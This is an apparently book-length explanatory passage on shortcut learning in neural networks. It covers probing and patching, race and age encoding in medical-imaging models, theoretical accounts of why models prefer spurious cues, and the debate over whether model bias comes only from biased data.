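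A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the cue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives three reasons: the probe may detect something that only correlates with the cue, as word frequency correlates with part of speech; later layers may never use the information; and a sufficiently powerful probe can score well by exploiting noise. In the bird example, a probe would find the background perfectly in models B, C and D, so it could not distinguish B, which ignores the background, from C and D, which use it.

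To test whether a model uses a cue, researchers change the model's activations and watch the output. One method, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe has found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts the main finding from this work, that a probe's performance need not match how much the information matters for the task. Patching instead copies activations from one input into the model's processing of another. If the copied activations carry information that the model uses, the output should change accordingly.

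*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probing with patching in a network that counts objects in images, and the two disagreed in both directions. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them reversed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a part of the network is irrelevant. The agreement between what can be read from activations and what affects the output also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied relations between a concept and the broader one it belongs to. In two Llama models, the relation could be read from directions in the activations, and those directions also influenced which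 word the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B, the relation could often be read reasonably well, but the directions had only weak control over the prediction.

An internal intervention gives the researcher more control than an edit to the input, but makes it harder to know exactly what changed. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) mentions, among the open questions about such methods, whether the intervention achieved the intended change (effectiveness) and whether it changed anything else (selectivity). According to *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, traces of a bias may persist in the activations after a researcher has projected it out, so an unchanged output could mean that the removal was incomplete.

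Erasing a cue from a model's activations can remove more than the cue. Editing the eight IMDB cues in the film reviews had hardly changed BERT's output, but when Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions for those same cues from BERT's activations, its accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. As a test of use, this would mean that BERT relied heavily on the cues, contrary to the result of the edits. They attribute the drop to the erasure destroying the model's whole representation of sentiment, a much coarser change than deleting a few words.

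*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) keeps part of the activations instead of removing it. The method collects images from different classes that a model assigns to the same class, and searches for a small set of directions that these images share. If the model gives the same answer when it receives only the component along those directions, that component is a candidate shortcut. For landbirds that a model mistakes for waterbirds, the component might represent water. The method needs no list of suspected cues, but it returns a set of numbers without identifying what they represent. The model might also confuse two birds because their bodies look alike, in which case the shared component would represent the core feature.

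### Race and age in medical images

The difference between encoding and use has caused the most controversy in medicine. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally believe to be impossible. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On X-rays the networks' AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had not supplied training data.

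They looked for a simple explanation and didn't find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays, and in most cases one ninth of the image worked nearly as well as the whole. The finding may not extend to every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, race prediction from ultrasound videos of the heart was less accurate, transferred poorly between hospitals, and seemed to depend on other differences between the patient groups.

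Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their results show that X-rays contain information about race, but not that a network trained to find disease uses it. They nevertheless conclude that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", while conceding that they relied on earlier studies for evidence of disparities and established no new ones. Unequal performance across racial groups is a reason to investigate when race can be predicted from the images, but the two could be unrelated.

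Gichoya and colleagues also found that they could predict race from the activations of a disease model. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined how much this kind of test can establish. They froze a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.78. It was 0.79 when the disease network had trained only on White patients, and 0.78 for a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and no X-rays. A network with random parameters still reached 0.67. Since a network that cannot have learned anything about race and disease scores about the same as a disease model, a good score is no evidence that a disease model uses race. Glocker and colleagues compare the test to a diagnostic test that misses no cases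 but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

Glocker and colleagues also found that part of the gap between groups came from the test data. On CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, a model wrongly labeled Black patients as having no finding more often than other patients. The difference disappeared when they resampled the test set to give the groups similar ages and disease rates. A gap remained for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. At the same decision threshold, the model caught 72% of cases in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. Further analysis gave no strong evidence that the model used race. Some statistical tests did suggest an association, and they warn that their visual inspection could miss weak associations.

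*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more direct method, which is to make a model encode age more strongly or more weakly and measure whether its unequal performance changes. The inequality should change if it comes from the model's use of age, and should stay the same if the encoding is incidental.

Their test has four steps:

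1. Train a network with a shared body and two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. A scaling factor controls how the age output affects the shared body during training. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age, a negative one suppresses it, and zero gives an ordinary disease model. With 25 factors and five random starts each, this yields 125 models.
2. Freeze each model and train a simple predictor of age on its activations. The average error in years measures the encoding. For chest X-rays, a network devoted to age had an error of 6.4 years, and always guessing the average age gave 13.6.
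3. Measure how steeply the rates of correct detections and false alarms change with the patient's age. A value of zero means no steady trend.
4. Calculate across all the models whether stronger encoding goes with greater inequality.

Patients with pleural effusion were on average only about three years older than those without it. The correlation between age error and inequality was −0.22, which is a weak sign of a shortcut because a larger error means the model encodes age less. Brown and colleagues then discarded some training examples to widen the age difference to 11.2 years, and the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they matched the ages instead, it was 0.12 and not statistically significant. The test therefore responded as it should when they strengthened or removed the association.

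The same experiment shows why a probe would not have been enough to tell whether a model uses age. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age for those trained on the matched data and by 47% per decade for those trained on the skewed data.

A model for skin conditions gave a different result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its accuracy varied with age even more than in the skewed X-ray data. But changing that encoding had no significant effect on this inequality, so Brown and colleagues looked to other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients. The acne result is close to the original effusion result, however. The correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07) for acne and −0.22 (p = 0.02) for effusion in the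 original X-ray data, where it counted as a shortcut. The comparison between the skewed and the matched X-rays is much stronger evidence that the method works.

They also applied the test to race, in models that detect an enlarged heart on X-rays from CheXpert. Stronger encoding of race correlated with greater inequality (0.47, positive this time because they measured encoding by accuracy instead of error). Some of the models that encoded race less were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate. Gichoya and colleagues' study lacked this kind of evidence, though the result covers only one condition, one dataset and a comparison of Black and White patients.

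Age is a real risk factor for many diseases, and a doctor would take it into account, so a model's use of age is not necessarily a shortcut. Brown and colleagues therefore call age's influence a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. The test indicates whether such an effect is present but doesn't measure its size. It needs age or race labels for the patients, models that vary enough in how strongly they encode the attribute, and groups large enough to measure inequality reliably. Because the test involves training a family of models, its result applies to a training setup. Testing a single finished model still requires changing its input or activations.

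## Where a shortcut comes from: the data, the learning procedure or both

BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same sentence pairs, but BERT came to rely on some cues that RoBERTa showed no sign of using, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. In other cases the data fully explain the shortcut, because a model that ignored the cue would make more mistakes.

We can separate the two contributions by considering the Bayes-optimal predictor, which makes the best possible use of unlimited examples from the training distribution. If it uses the cue, the data favour the cue. If the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the cue does not, the data favour the core feature, and a model that relies on the cue does so because of its learning procedure or because it was trained on too few examples. If both predict the label perfectly, the data favour neither.

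### When the data favour the cue

Suppose that half of the photographs in a set show waterbirds. The bird's body indicates the right label only 90% of the time, because many birds are small or half hidden, while the background does so 95% of the time. Suppose their errors are independent for each kind of bird. Then the background alone is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of the photographs, and the body alone is right in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. When the two disagree, the odds are therefore 19 to 9 that the background is right.

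When the bird and background conflict, the best predictor always follows the background. It scores 95%, against 90% for a model that uses only the bird. The bird still affects its confidence, which is 99.4% when bird and background agree and 68% when they don't. Any sufficiently flexible model will approach this predictor if ERM works as intended and has enough data, so the data and the objective are enough to produce the shortcut. If the background later stops predicting the label, the predictor's accuracy falls to 50%, while the model that uses only the bird still scores 90%.

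*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on programs that pick an algorithm to suit a problem, defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in deployment. This definition does not cover every shortcut, because models also adopt cues that add no information beyond the core feature even in training.

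Still, data that favour the cue are probably more common than they seem. The bird's body defines the label, but a model has only the picture, so how useful the body is depends on how clearly the picture shows it. In the earlier example with 1,000 photographs, the background was right 98% of the time and a realistic model of the bird's body 97%. If their errors are independent, the background is right in about three of every five cases where the two disagree.

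More data of the same kind can make matters worse. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is

(bits needed to describe the model) + N × (bits needed per label, given the model),

where N is the number of examples. A simple model wins when N is small, and a more predictive one wins once the savings on the labels pay for its extra complexity. In the bird example, a predictor that uses only the body needs 0.47 bits per label, and one that uses body and background needs 0.17. If adding the background made the model 3,000 bits longer, an ideal learner would ignore it below about 10,000 examples and use it above.

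Backgrounds are usually simple, so this protection matters more for complicated cues. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with a small watermark at the edge. Each source of images had its own set of watermark patterns, which a network had to memorize before it could exploit them. The theory predicts that a network will ignore the watermarks until it has enough data to make memorizing them worthwhile. Marty and colleagues report that the networks moved from one kind of feature to another in the predicted order.

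When using the cue lowers average loss on the training distribution, longer training or a better optimizer won't remove the shortcut. Engineers have to weaken the association between the cue and the label in the data, or train with an objective other than minimizing that average loss. Either change lowers accuracy on data that resemble the training set, by five percentage points in the bird example, so an engineer who judges by an ordinary test split will conclude that the change made the classifier worse.

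### When the cue and the core feature predict equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied what networks do when several features each predict the label perfectly. For example, of the nine possible combinations of three colours and three shapes, a training set might contain only red squares with label 1, green ellipses with label 2 and blue triangles with label 3. A network can classify all of these correctly by using colour, shape or both.

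The other six combinations show whether the network uses colour or shape. Given a red triangle, a network that uses colour answers 1, while a network that uses shape answers 3. The researchers score each network on all nine combinations twice, once with colour as the correct answer and once with shape. A network that uses only colour scores 100% by colour and 33.3% by shape, because the two give the same answer in three of the nine combinations.

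They ran this test on simple symbols that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation, and on photographs of faces labeled by ethnicity, gender and age. They trained three architectures ten times each: a fully connected network, a convolutional one (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. On the symbols, all three scored close to 100% by colour. The fully connected network and the transformer did not use the other features, while ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On the faces, all three relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. No single feature dominated, and none explained the networks' perfect scores on the diagonal, so the networks were probably using another, unlabeled cue.

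Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by descriptive complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce something. Nobody can compute this length in general, so they looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn a feature's labels with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order matches ResNet20's order of preference.

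Simple features have an advantage because of how a network's parameters determine its behaviour. Earlier theoretical work argued that randomly chosen parameters produce a particular function f with probability at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the function's complexity and a and b are constants. If so, simple functions take up far more of the parameter space, and training is more likely to end at a simple function. This tendency, called simplicity bias, often helps networks generalize, but it becomes a problem when the simplest rule is wrong.

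Another experiment supports this account. The researchers shifted the parameters of networks that relied on one feature by a random amount, then retrained them on the diagonal. Networks that had relied on colour did so again even after a large shift, while those that had relied on other features moved towards relying on colour.

The evidence has limits. In that experiment, shape withstood larger shifts than scale, although shape is more complex. The researchers measured complexity with a ResNet, so a "simple" feature may just be one that suits ResNets. They also estimated complexity only for the symbols, so the suggestion that networks prefer ethnicity because skin colour is simple remains a guess. They infer from the agreement among their networks that the order depends only on the features, not the architecture. That goes too far, since a fully connected network sorted Geirhos and colleagues'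 stars and moons by position, which a convolutional design would have prevented.

The diagonal data, with the same labels, would also be a good training set for a colour classifier, so they give no grounds for calling colour the wrong rule. The colour rule and the shape rule both score perfectly on a validation split from the diagonal, and an engineer cannot give minority examples more weight because there are none. The remedy has to use information from outside the dataset, such as a few red triangles, an architecture that cannot use colour, or a person's indication of which part of the image matters.

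### When the data favour the core feature

Shortcuts can appear even when the core feature is never wrong and the cue often is. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, demonstrated this with an artificial task. Each input is a list of d = 300 numbers:

x = [B·z, y, noise]

The label y is 1 or −1. The second number is the core feature, which always equals y and so predicts the label perfectly. The cue z equals y in 90% of the training examples and is multiplied by B = 10, which makes it ten times as large as the core feature. The other 298 numbers are random. The model is linear. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and predicts the label from the score's sign.

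The researchers trained it on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the cue indicated the correct label only 10% of the time. A model that used only the second number would have scored 100%. The trained model scored 100% on the training set but less than 40% on the test set, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Its training loss was about a billionth, so the optimizer had not stalled. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the cue was right and about 30% when the cue was wrong. It had learned the cue and used the random numbers to memorize the training examples where the cue was wrong.

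The loss function is the cause. An example's margin, m, is its label times its score, so it is positive for a right answer and grows with confidence. The usual loss for classification, log(1 + e^(−m)), keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss further. Training therefore keeps enlarging the weights, and only their proportions matter in the end. Earlier work had proved that these proportions approach those of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

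Suppose the cue is wrong in one of the 1,000 training examples. Relying on the core feature takes a weight of 1 on the second number, for a squared length of 1. The cue is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 produces the same margin in the other 999 examples, for a squared length of only 0.01. That weight gives the exception a margin of −1, which must rise by 2 to reach 1. The exception's 298 random numbers form a pattern of length about 17 (the square root of 298) that no other example shares. Weights of length 2/17 along this pattern raise the margin by 2 and add only 0.014 to the squared length. The total is 0.024, compared with 1 for the core feature. The pattern overlaps slightly with the random numbers in other examples, and compensating for this raises the total, but it stays far below 1. The max-margin solution therefore uses the cue and memorizes the exception.

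Each additional exception needs its own pattern, which makes memorizing harder. Having more random numbers makes it easier, because the boost to a memorized example grows in proportion to d, while the disturbance to the others grows only with the square root of d. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cue outweighs the core feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, d is large enough relative to the number of exceptions, and B is large enough. Accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%. In their experiment, the expected share of exceptions is exactly a tenth, and the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so the experiment is separate evidence of the effect rather than a clear instance of the theorem.

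The result also challenges the idea that shortcuts require a model with more parameters than examples. This one had 300 weights and 1,000 examples.

### Controlling the margin

A second theorem suggests a remedy. If a linear model has fewer weights than training examples and gives every example in this task exactly the same margin, then it uses only the core feature. The core feature contributes equally to every example's margin, but the cue raises the margin where it matches the label and lowers it where it doesn't. The 298 weights on random numbers cannot cancel those differences across 1,000 examples.

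Puli and colleagues therefore tried four losses that discourage very large margins. One applies the usual loss to m(1 − σ(m/T)) instead of m, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and T is a constant. This loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T and rises beyond it. Another matches the usual loss up to a chosen margin, then rises again as a mirror image. The other two add a penalty to the usual loss, either λ·log(1 + f²) or λ·f², where f is the model's score and λ sets the penalty's strength. The version with the λ·f² penalty already existed under the name spectral decoupling.

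They then trained neural networks on CelebA, where sex is the cue for hair colour, on Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water, and on CivilComments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the range across the four losses. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using group labels in the validation split for the first two columns of results, but had only class labels for the last two.

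| Dataset | ERM, with group labels | Margin control, with group labels | ERM, without | Margin control, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 | 57.5 | 70.3–76.7 |
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 69.1 | 74.5–78.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 | 60.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

All four losses beat ERM on every dataset, but each figure is the mean of only two runs. With group labels, the standard deviation for ERM on CelebA was 9.4 points, about as large as the improvement. The advantage on CelebA is more convincing without group labels. It is unclear how well the theorem explains these gains, because a network with more parameters than examples can give every example the same margin by memorizing.

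ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In the best run, examples with and without a helpful cue had similar losses. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both settings make training too unstable for margins to keep growing, which would have an effect similar to margin control.

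The choice of loss matters even for a linear model. Least squares, which pushes every score towards the label itself, would have solved the artificial task. A perfect least-squares fit gives every example a margin of 1, and by the second theorem only the core feature can produce that margin on every example.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a related result for labels that contain random error. In their setting, the label depends only on the core feature, and the cue is correlated with that feature. They measure reliance on the cue by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one, as if swapping a boat for a truck but keeping the blue background, and checking whether the output still follows the original label. Plain least squares shows no reliance on average. Reliance appears when they add a penalty on large weights, because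 the model can then reduce the penalty by shifting some weight from the core feature to the cue.

They also prove that the penalty with the lowest loss on ordinary test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. An engineer who tunes the penalty in the usual way therefore accepts some reliance in return for a lower loss. High weight decay seemed to have the opposite effect on CelebA, so a penalty on the weights is not a dependable remedy.

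Controlling margins has limits too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyze linear networks trained with squared error on data that form clusters, most of them dominated by the cue. They prove that the cue can dominate the decision even when a penalty controls the margins. The reason is the spread within each cluster. If the cluster centres lie at distance 1 in perpendicular directions, the weight on a cluster's direction has the size

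π / (σ² + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the spread, taken to be equal in all clusters. With a spread of 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With a spread of 0.001, both get nearly 1. Puli and colleagues' core feature had no spread at all, which made equal margins possible. Real birds vary, and a linear model then has to compromise between the groups, mostly in favour of the larger ones.

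### Cues that a network learns first

Mechanisms other than max-margin training can also make a classifier rely on a shortcut when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a network with one hidden layer and a core feature that is harder to compute than the cue. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither predicts the label alone. The third number is the cue, which matches the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. The network sees new examples at every step, so memorizing them does not help.

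At first both features grow exponentially inside the network, but the cue has a large head start because it correlates with the label by itself. Soon the network classifies the majority examples with large margins, so their loss is small and they no longer help it learn the core feature. The minority examples still have a large loss, but there are too few of them to compensate. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% in the majority and 0% in the minority. This happens even with enough examples for the network to learn the core feature if there were no cue.

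For a fixed λ they have simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, the core feature eventually overtook the cue, although the network kept the cue in a separate set of neurons. In the simplified version, the core feature grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ).

R is about 0.40 when the minority makes up 10% of the examples, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. Longer training may therefore be enough when minority examples are fairly common, but the training time needed becomes very long when they are rare.

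Size can give a cue the same kind of head start as simplicity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that a network learns the cue faster early in training if

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the cue and the core feature, and α measures how often the cue goes with the label. In Puli and colleagues' task, the corresponding numbers are 10 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 8 for the cue and 1 for the core feature. They object that being learned first does not explain why a cue stays in use after the network could have learned something better. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis answers this for their network, where the early success of the cue holds back the core feature.

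When the data favour the core feature, changing the loss, changing the learning rate or training for longer can in principle remove the shortcut without new data. Adding minority examples also helps, because it makes memorizing them harder and speeds up the learning of the core feature. Giving existing minority examples more weight is less reliable, because in a linear model that can classify every training example correctly, reweighting leads to the same max-margin solution as unweighted training. Discarding majority examples does change the solution, but it leaves a smaller dataset that is easier to memorize.

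Margin control is a poor choice when the data favour the cue. The best predictor in the first bird example is 99.4% confident in some answers and 68% confident in others, so equal margins would be wrong.

### Predictivity and availability

In most real datasets both features are imperfect, and even the best predictor uses the cue to some extent. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measure how far a model goes beyond that. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Their measure is

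shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best predictor.

Reliance here means how closely a model's answers follow the cue compared with how closely they follow the core feature. The data justify as much reliance as the best predictor shows, and the learning procedure adds the rest, which is the shortcut bias.

The researchers used artificial data in which the core feature was right 90% of the time, and varied how often the cue was right and how large it was in the input. When the two were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. If the cue was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

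In images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, a convolutional network also relied on the circle's colour when the circle was much larger, even if the square's colour predicted the class better. Networks may rely on backgrounds for the same reason, since a background usually fills more of a photograph than the object does. When Hermann and colleagues enlarged the birds in Waterbirds, or removed patches or colour from the background, accuracy improved on pictures where the background did not match the bird's usual habitat.

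They also show that a wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is availability and μ measures predictivity. μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. A cue that is right 85% of the time would therefore have more influence than a core feature that is right 90% of the time if it were more than about 1.24 times as available. But the derivation involves several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in a ninth derivative. The rule predicts which feature has more influence but gives little indication of how much more.

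The same theory predicts no such bias in linear networks. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, but the difference is probably due to the data. Hermann and colleagues' classes overlap, and their inputs contain no random numbers for a linear model to memorize, so a single set of weights is best. In that set, a cue ten times as large gets a tenth of the weight. In Puli and colleagues' task, many sets of weights classify every training example correctly, and training converges to the one with the smallest norm, which favours large features.

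### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many classifiers now start from a network trained on images without category labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and an engineer trains a small classifier on these lists. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found shortcuts in several of these networks and attributed them more to the learning procedure than to the data. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

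Attribution maps show which parts of two images make their representations similar. For CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, two pictures of garbage trucks were similar because both contained a written logo. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to recognize different crops of the same image, the similarity came from the trucks themselves. But for pictures of people holding fish, the similarity in all three networks came from the people and hardly at all from the fish.

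Kauffmann and colleagues trace these differences to the training tasks. Written text helps to match a picture with its caption, so CLIP learns to represent text. A person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops of it, so detecting the person is enough to match two crops. These learned features affected the classifiers that used them. When a logo was added to every truck picture, the CLIP-based classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while the other two hardly changed. On fish pictures that all contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins, while an ordinary supervised network lost only two percentage points.

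The evidence that the learning procedure causes shortcuts varies in strength. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the internet, so its data, its training task or both could explain why it represents text. A COVID-19 classifier built on a medical version of CLIP also relied on writing in the images, and it gave false alarms for 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays in one of its two image collections. But that collection provided all the COVID-19 cases in the training set and only 168 of the 2,720 COVID-negative images, so the labeled data were also strongly biased.

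The best evidence comes from a program that detects defects in manufactured products. It learns only from pictures of flawless products, so its training data cannot contain any association between a cue and a defect. It scores a new picture by its squared pixel-by-pixel distance from the most similar training pictures. This formula counts fine-grained noise as well as real damage, and the program came to depend partly on the noise. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smoothed away the noise, the program missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

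Blurring the pictures before giving them to the program restored almost all of the lost performance. For CLIP, the researchers removed the internal channels that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the trucks with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. They argue for making such repairs in the shared network, because otherwise engineers have to find and fix the same shortcut in every classifier built on it.

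## The claim that biased models come only from biased data

Max-margin training can produce a shortcut even when the data favour the core feature, so the data are not the only cause of shortcuts. Many researchers still hold that, in practice, model bias comes from biased data. The best-known dispute about this claim began in June 2020 over PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated face into a sharp one.

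PULSE cannot recover the original face, because many different faces shrink to the same few pixels. It uses a generator, a network that produces artificial photographs, and searches the faces this network can make for one that shrinks to the given pixels (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020). The generator, StyleGAN, had learned from a collection of portraits called Flickr-Faces-HQ. On June 20, a Twitter user posted a pixelated but recognizable picture of Barack Obama, which PULSE had turned into a White man. VentureBeat reported that the same happened with a picture of Muhammad Ali.

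Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the network had learned mainly from pictures of White people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that she was sick of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias", she wrote, in a message that the AI Incident Database preserves.

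The Gradient, an online magazine, collected the rest of the exchange. LeCun answered that he had not written "only", and he listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and how people deploy the system. But he argued that data is the primary source, because modern networks learn features from raw inputs and engineers no longer design them by hand. He treated inductive bias as a separate matter and said that the choice of architecture would not bias a system against particular kinds of people. Gebru pointed him to a tutorial she had given with a colleague and later ended the exchange, writing that she had better things to do.

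Gebru's objection was about harms. She did not make a technical argument in these messages, but others did. The computer scientist Charles Isbell pointed to the inductive biases of learning algorithms, and the language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg wrote that systems trained on slightly biased data become more biased than the data. When LeCun recommended showing the network equal numbers of each category, another researcher replied that this was also an algorithmic choice.

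### The argument and its first test

The data-only argument is stronger than anything LeCun defended. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A learning procedure reproduces the regularities in its training data.
2. If the data contain no skew, the model's output contains none either.
3. The remedy for a biased model is therefore better data.

The idea is at least as old as the saying "garbage in, garbage out", which Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski trace to a 1957 article about army mathematicians and their computers. The argument is most convincing when limited, as LeCun limits it, to general-purpose networks that learn from raw inputs. Nothing in the design of such a network refers to race, so a preference for White faces would have to come from the training examples.

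LeCun's Senegal example keeps the system fixed and changes the data, so it can show that the data matter but not whether anything else does. Testing that requires keeping the data fixed and changing the system. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) made both comparisons in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, using pictures of cats and dogs. They trained one generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, and another on the reverse. Then they shrank test pictures to 8 by 8 pixels and restored them with PULSE and with posterior sampling, which estimates how probable each possible original is and draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities.

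| Cats in the generator's training data | Method | Cats restored as dogs | Dogs restored as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| 20% | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 80% | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 |
| 80% | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

LeCun was right that the data determine which animal fares worse. But with the same generator, how unevenly the errors fall depends on the method. Posterior sampling makes roughly the same number of errors on cats and dogs, though the rarer animal still has the higher error rate.

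A short calculation explains why a method can exaggerate an imbalance. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that even the most catlike blur is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that this blur shows a dog is then

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

If 80% of the data is dogs, a program that always gives the most probable answer will produce a dog every time. It will also make the fewest mistakes. In the experiment with 20% cats, PULSE made 111 errors in total and posterior sampling made 129, so someone comparing overall accuracy would have preferred PULSE.

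Menon and colleagues had found no fault in their search procedure that explained the bias. Neither searching a different region of the generator's possible outputs nor starting from many random points helped. The search found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of White people and about 87% to 90% of the other groups, which did not fit the pattern they were trying to explain. They therefore blamed StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were White. But their checks varied the settings of a single method and kept its rule for choosing among possible originals. Jalal and colleagues changed that rule, but they used a different generator for each method when they tested faces, so neither group settled how much the rule contributed to the picture of Obama.

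### Predictions more skewed than the data

Classifiers can exaggerate an imbalance in the same way. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) calls this bias amplification and studies it in models that name the activity in a photograph and say whether a man or a woman is performing it. Women were 66% of the people in the training pictures of cooking, but 84% in the model's predictions for new pictures. The difference, 0.18, is the amplification for cooking. The average over all activities in the imSitu collection was 0.050, and amplification was larger for activities that were already heavily skewed.

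In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found three faults in this measure. One is that it counts only positive associations, so it misses some changes when there are more than two groups. Another is that it ignores how common each group is. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so the measure associates ovens with men. But men make up about 71% of the people in the collection, so ovens are actually associated with women. When the model exaggerated that association, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

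Third, the measure does not distinguish errors about the object from errors about the person. The share of men among people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions, even though the model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men. The increase came from mistaking women with keyboards for men, so improving the object detector would not have fixed it.

Their corrected measure handles the two directions separately. For the influence of a cue on the predicted label, it is the average, over all cue values and labels, of

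s × [ P(predicted label | cue) − P(true label | cue) ],

where s is 1 if the cue and the label go together more often than chance and −1 if they go together less often.

In the earlier bird example, the background is right 95% of the time and the bird's visible body 90%, so the most accurate predictor follows the background whenever the two conflict. Over water, it labels 100% of the pictures "waterbird" when 95% show one, an excess of 0.05. Over land, it labels none of them "waterbird" when 5% show one, which is another 0.05 in the direction of the association. The amplification is therefore 0.05. The first premise fails here even for the best possible learner. Its probabilities match the data exactly, but choosing the more probable label makes its predictions more skewed than the data.

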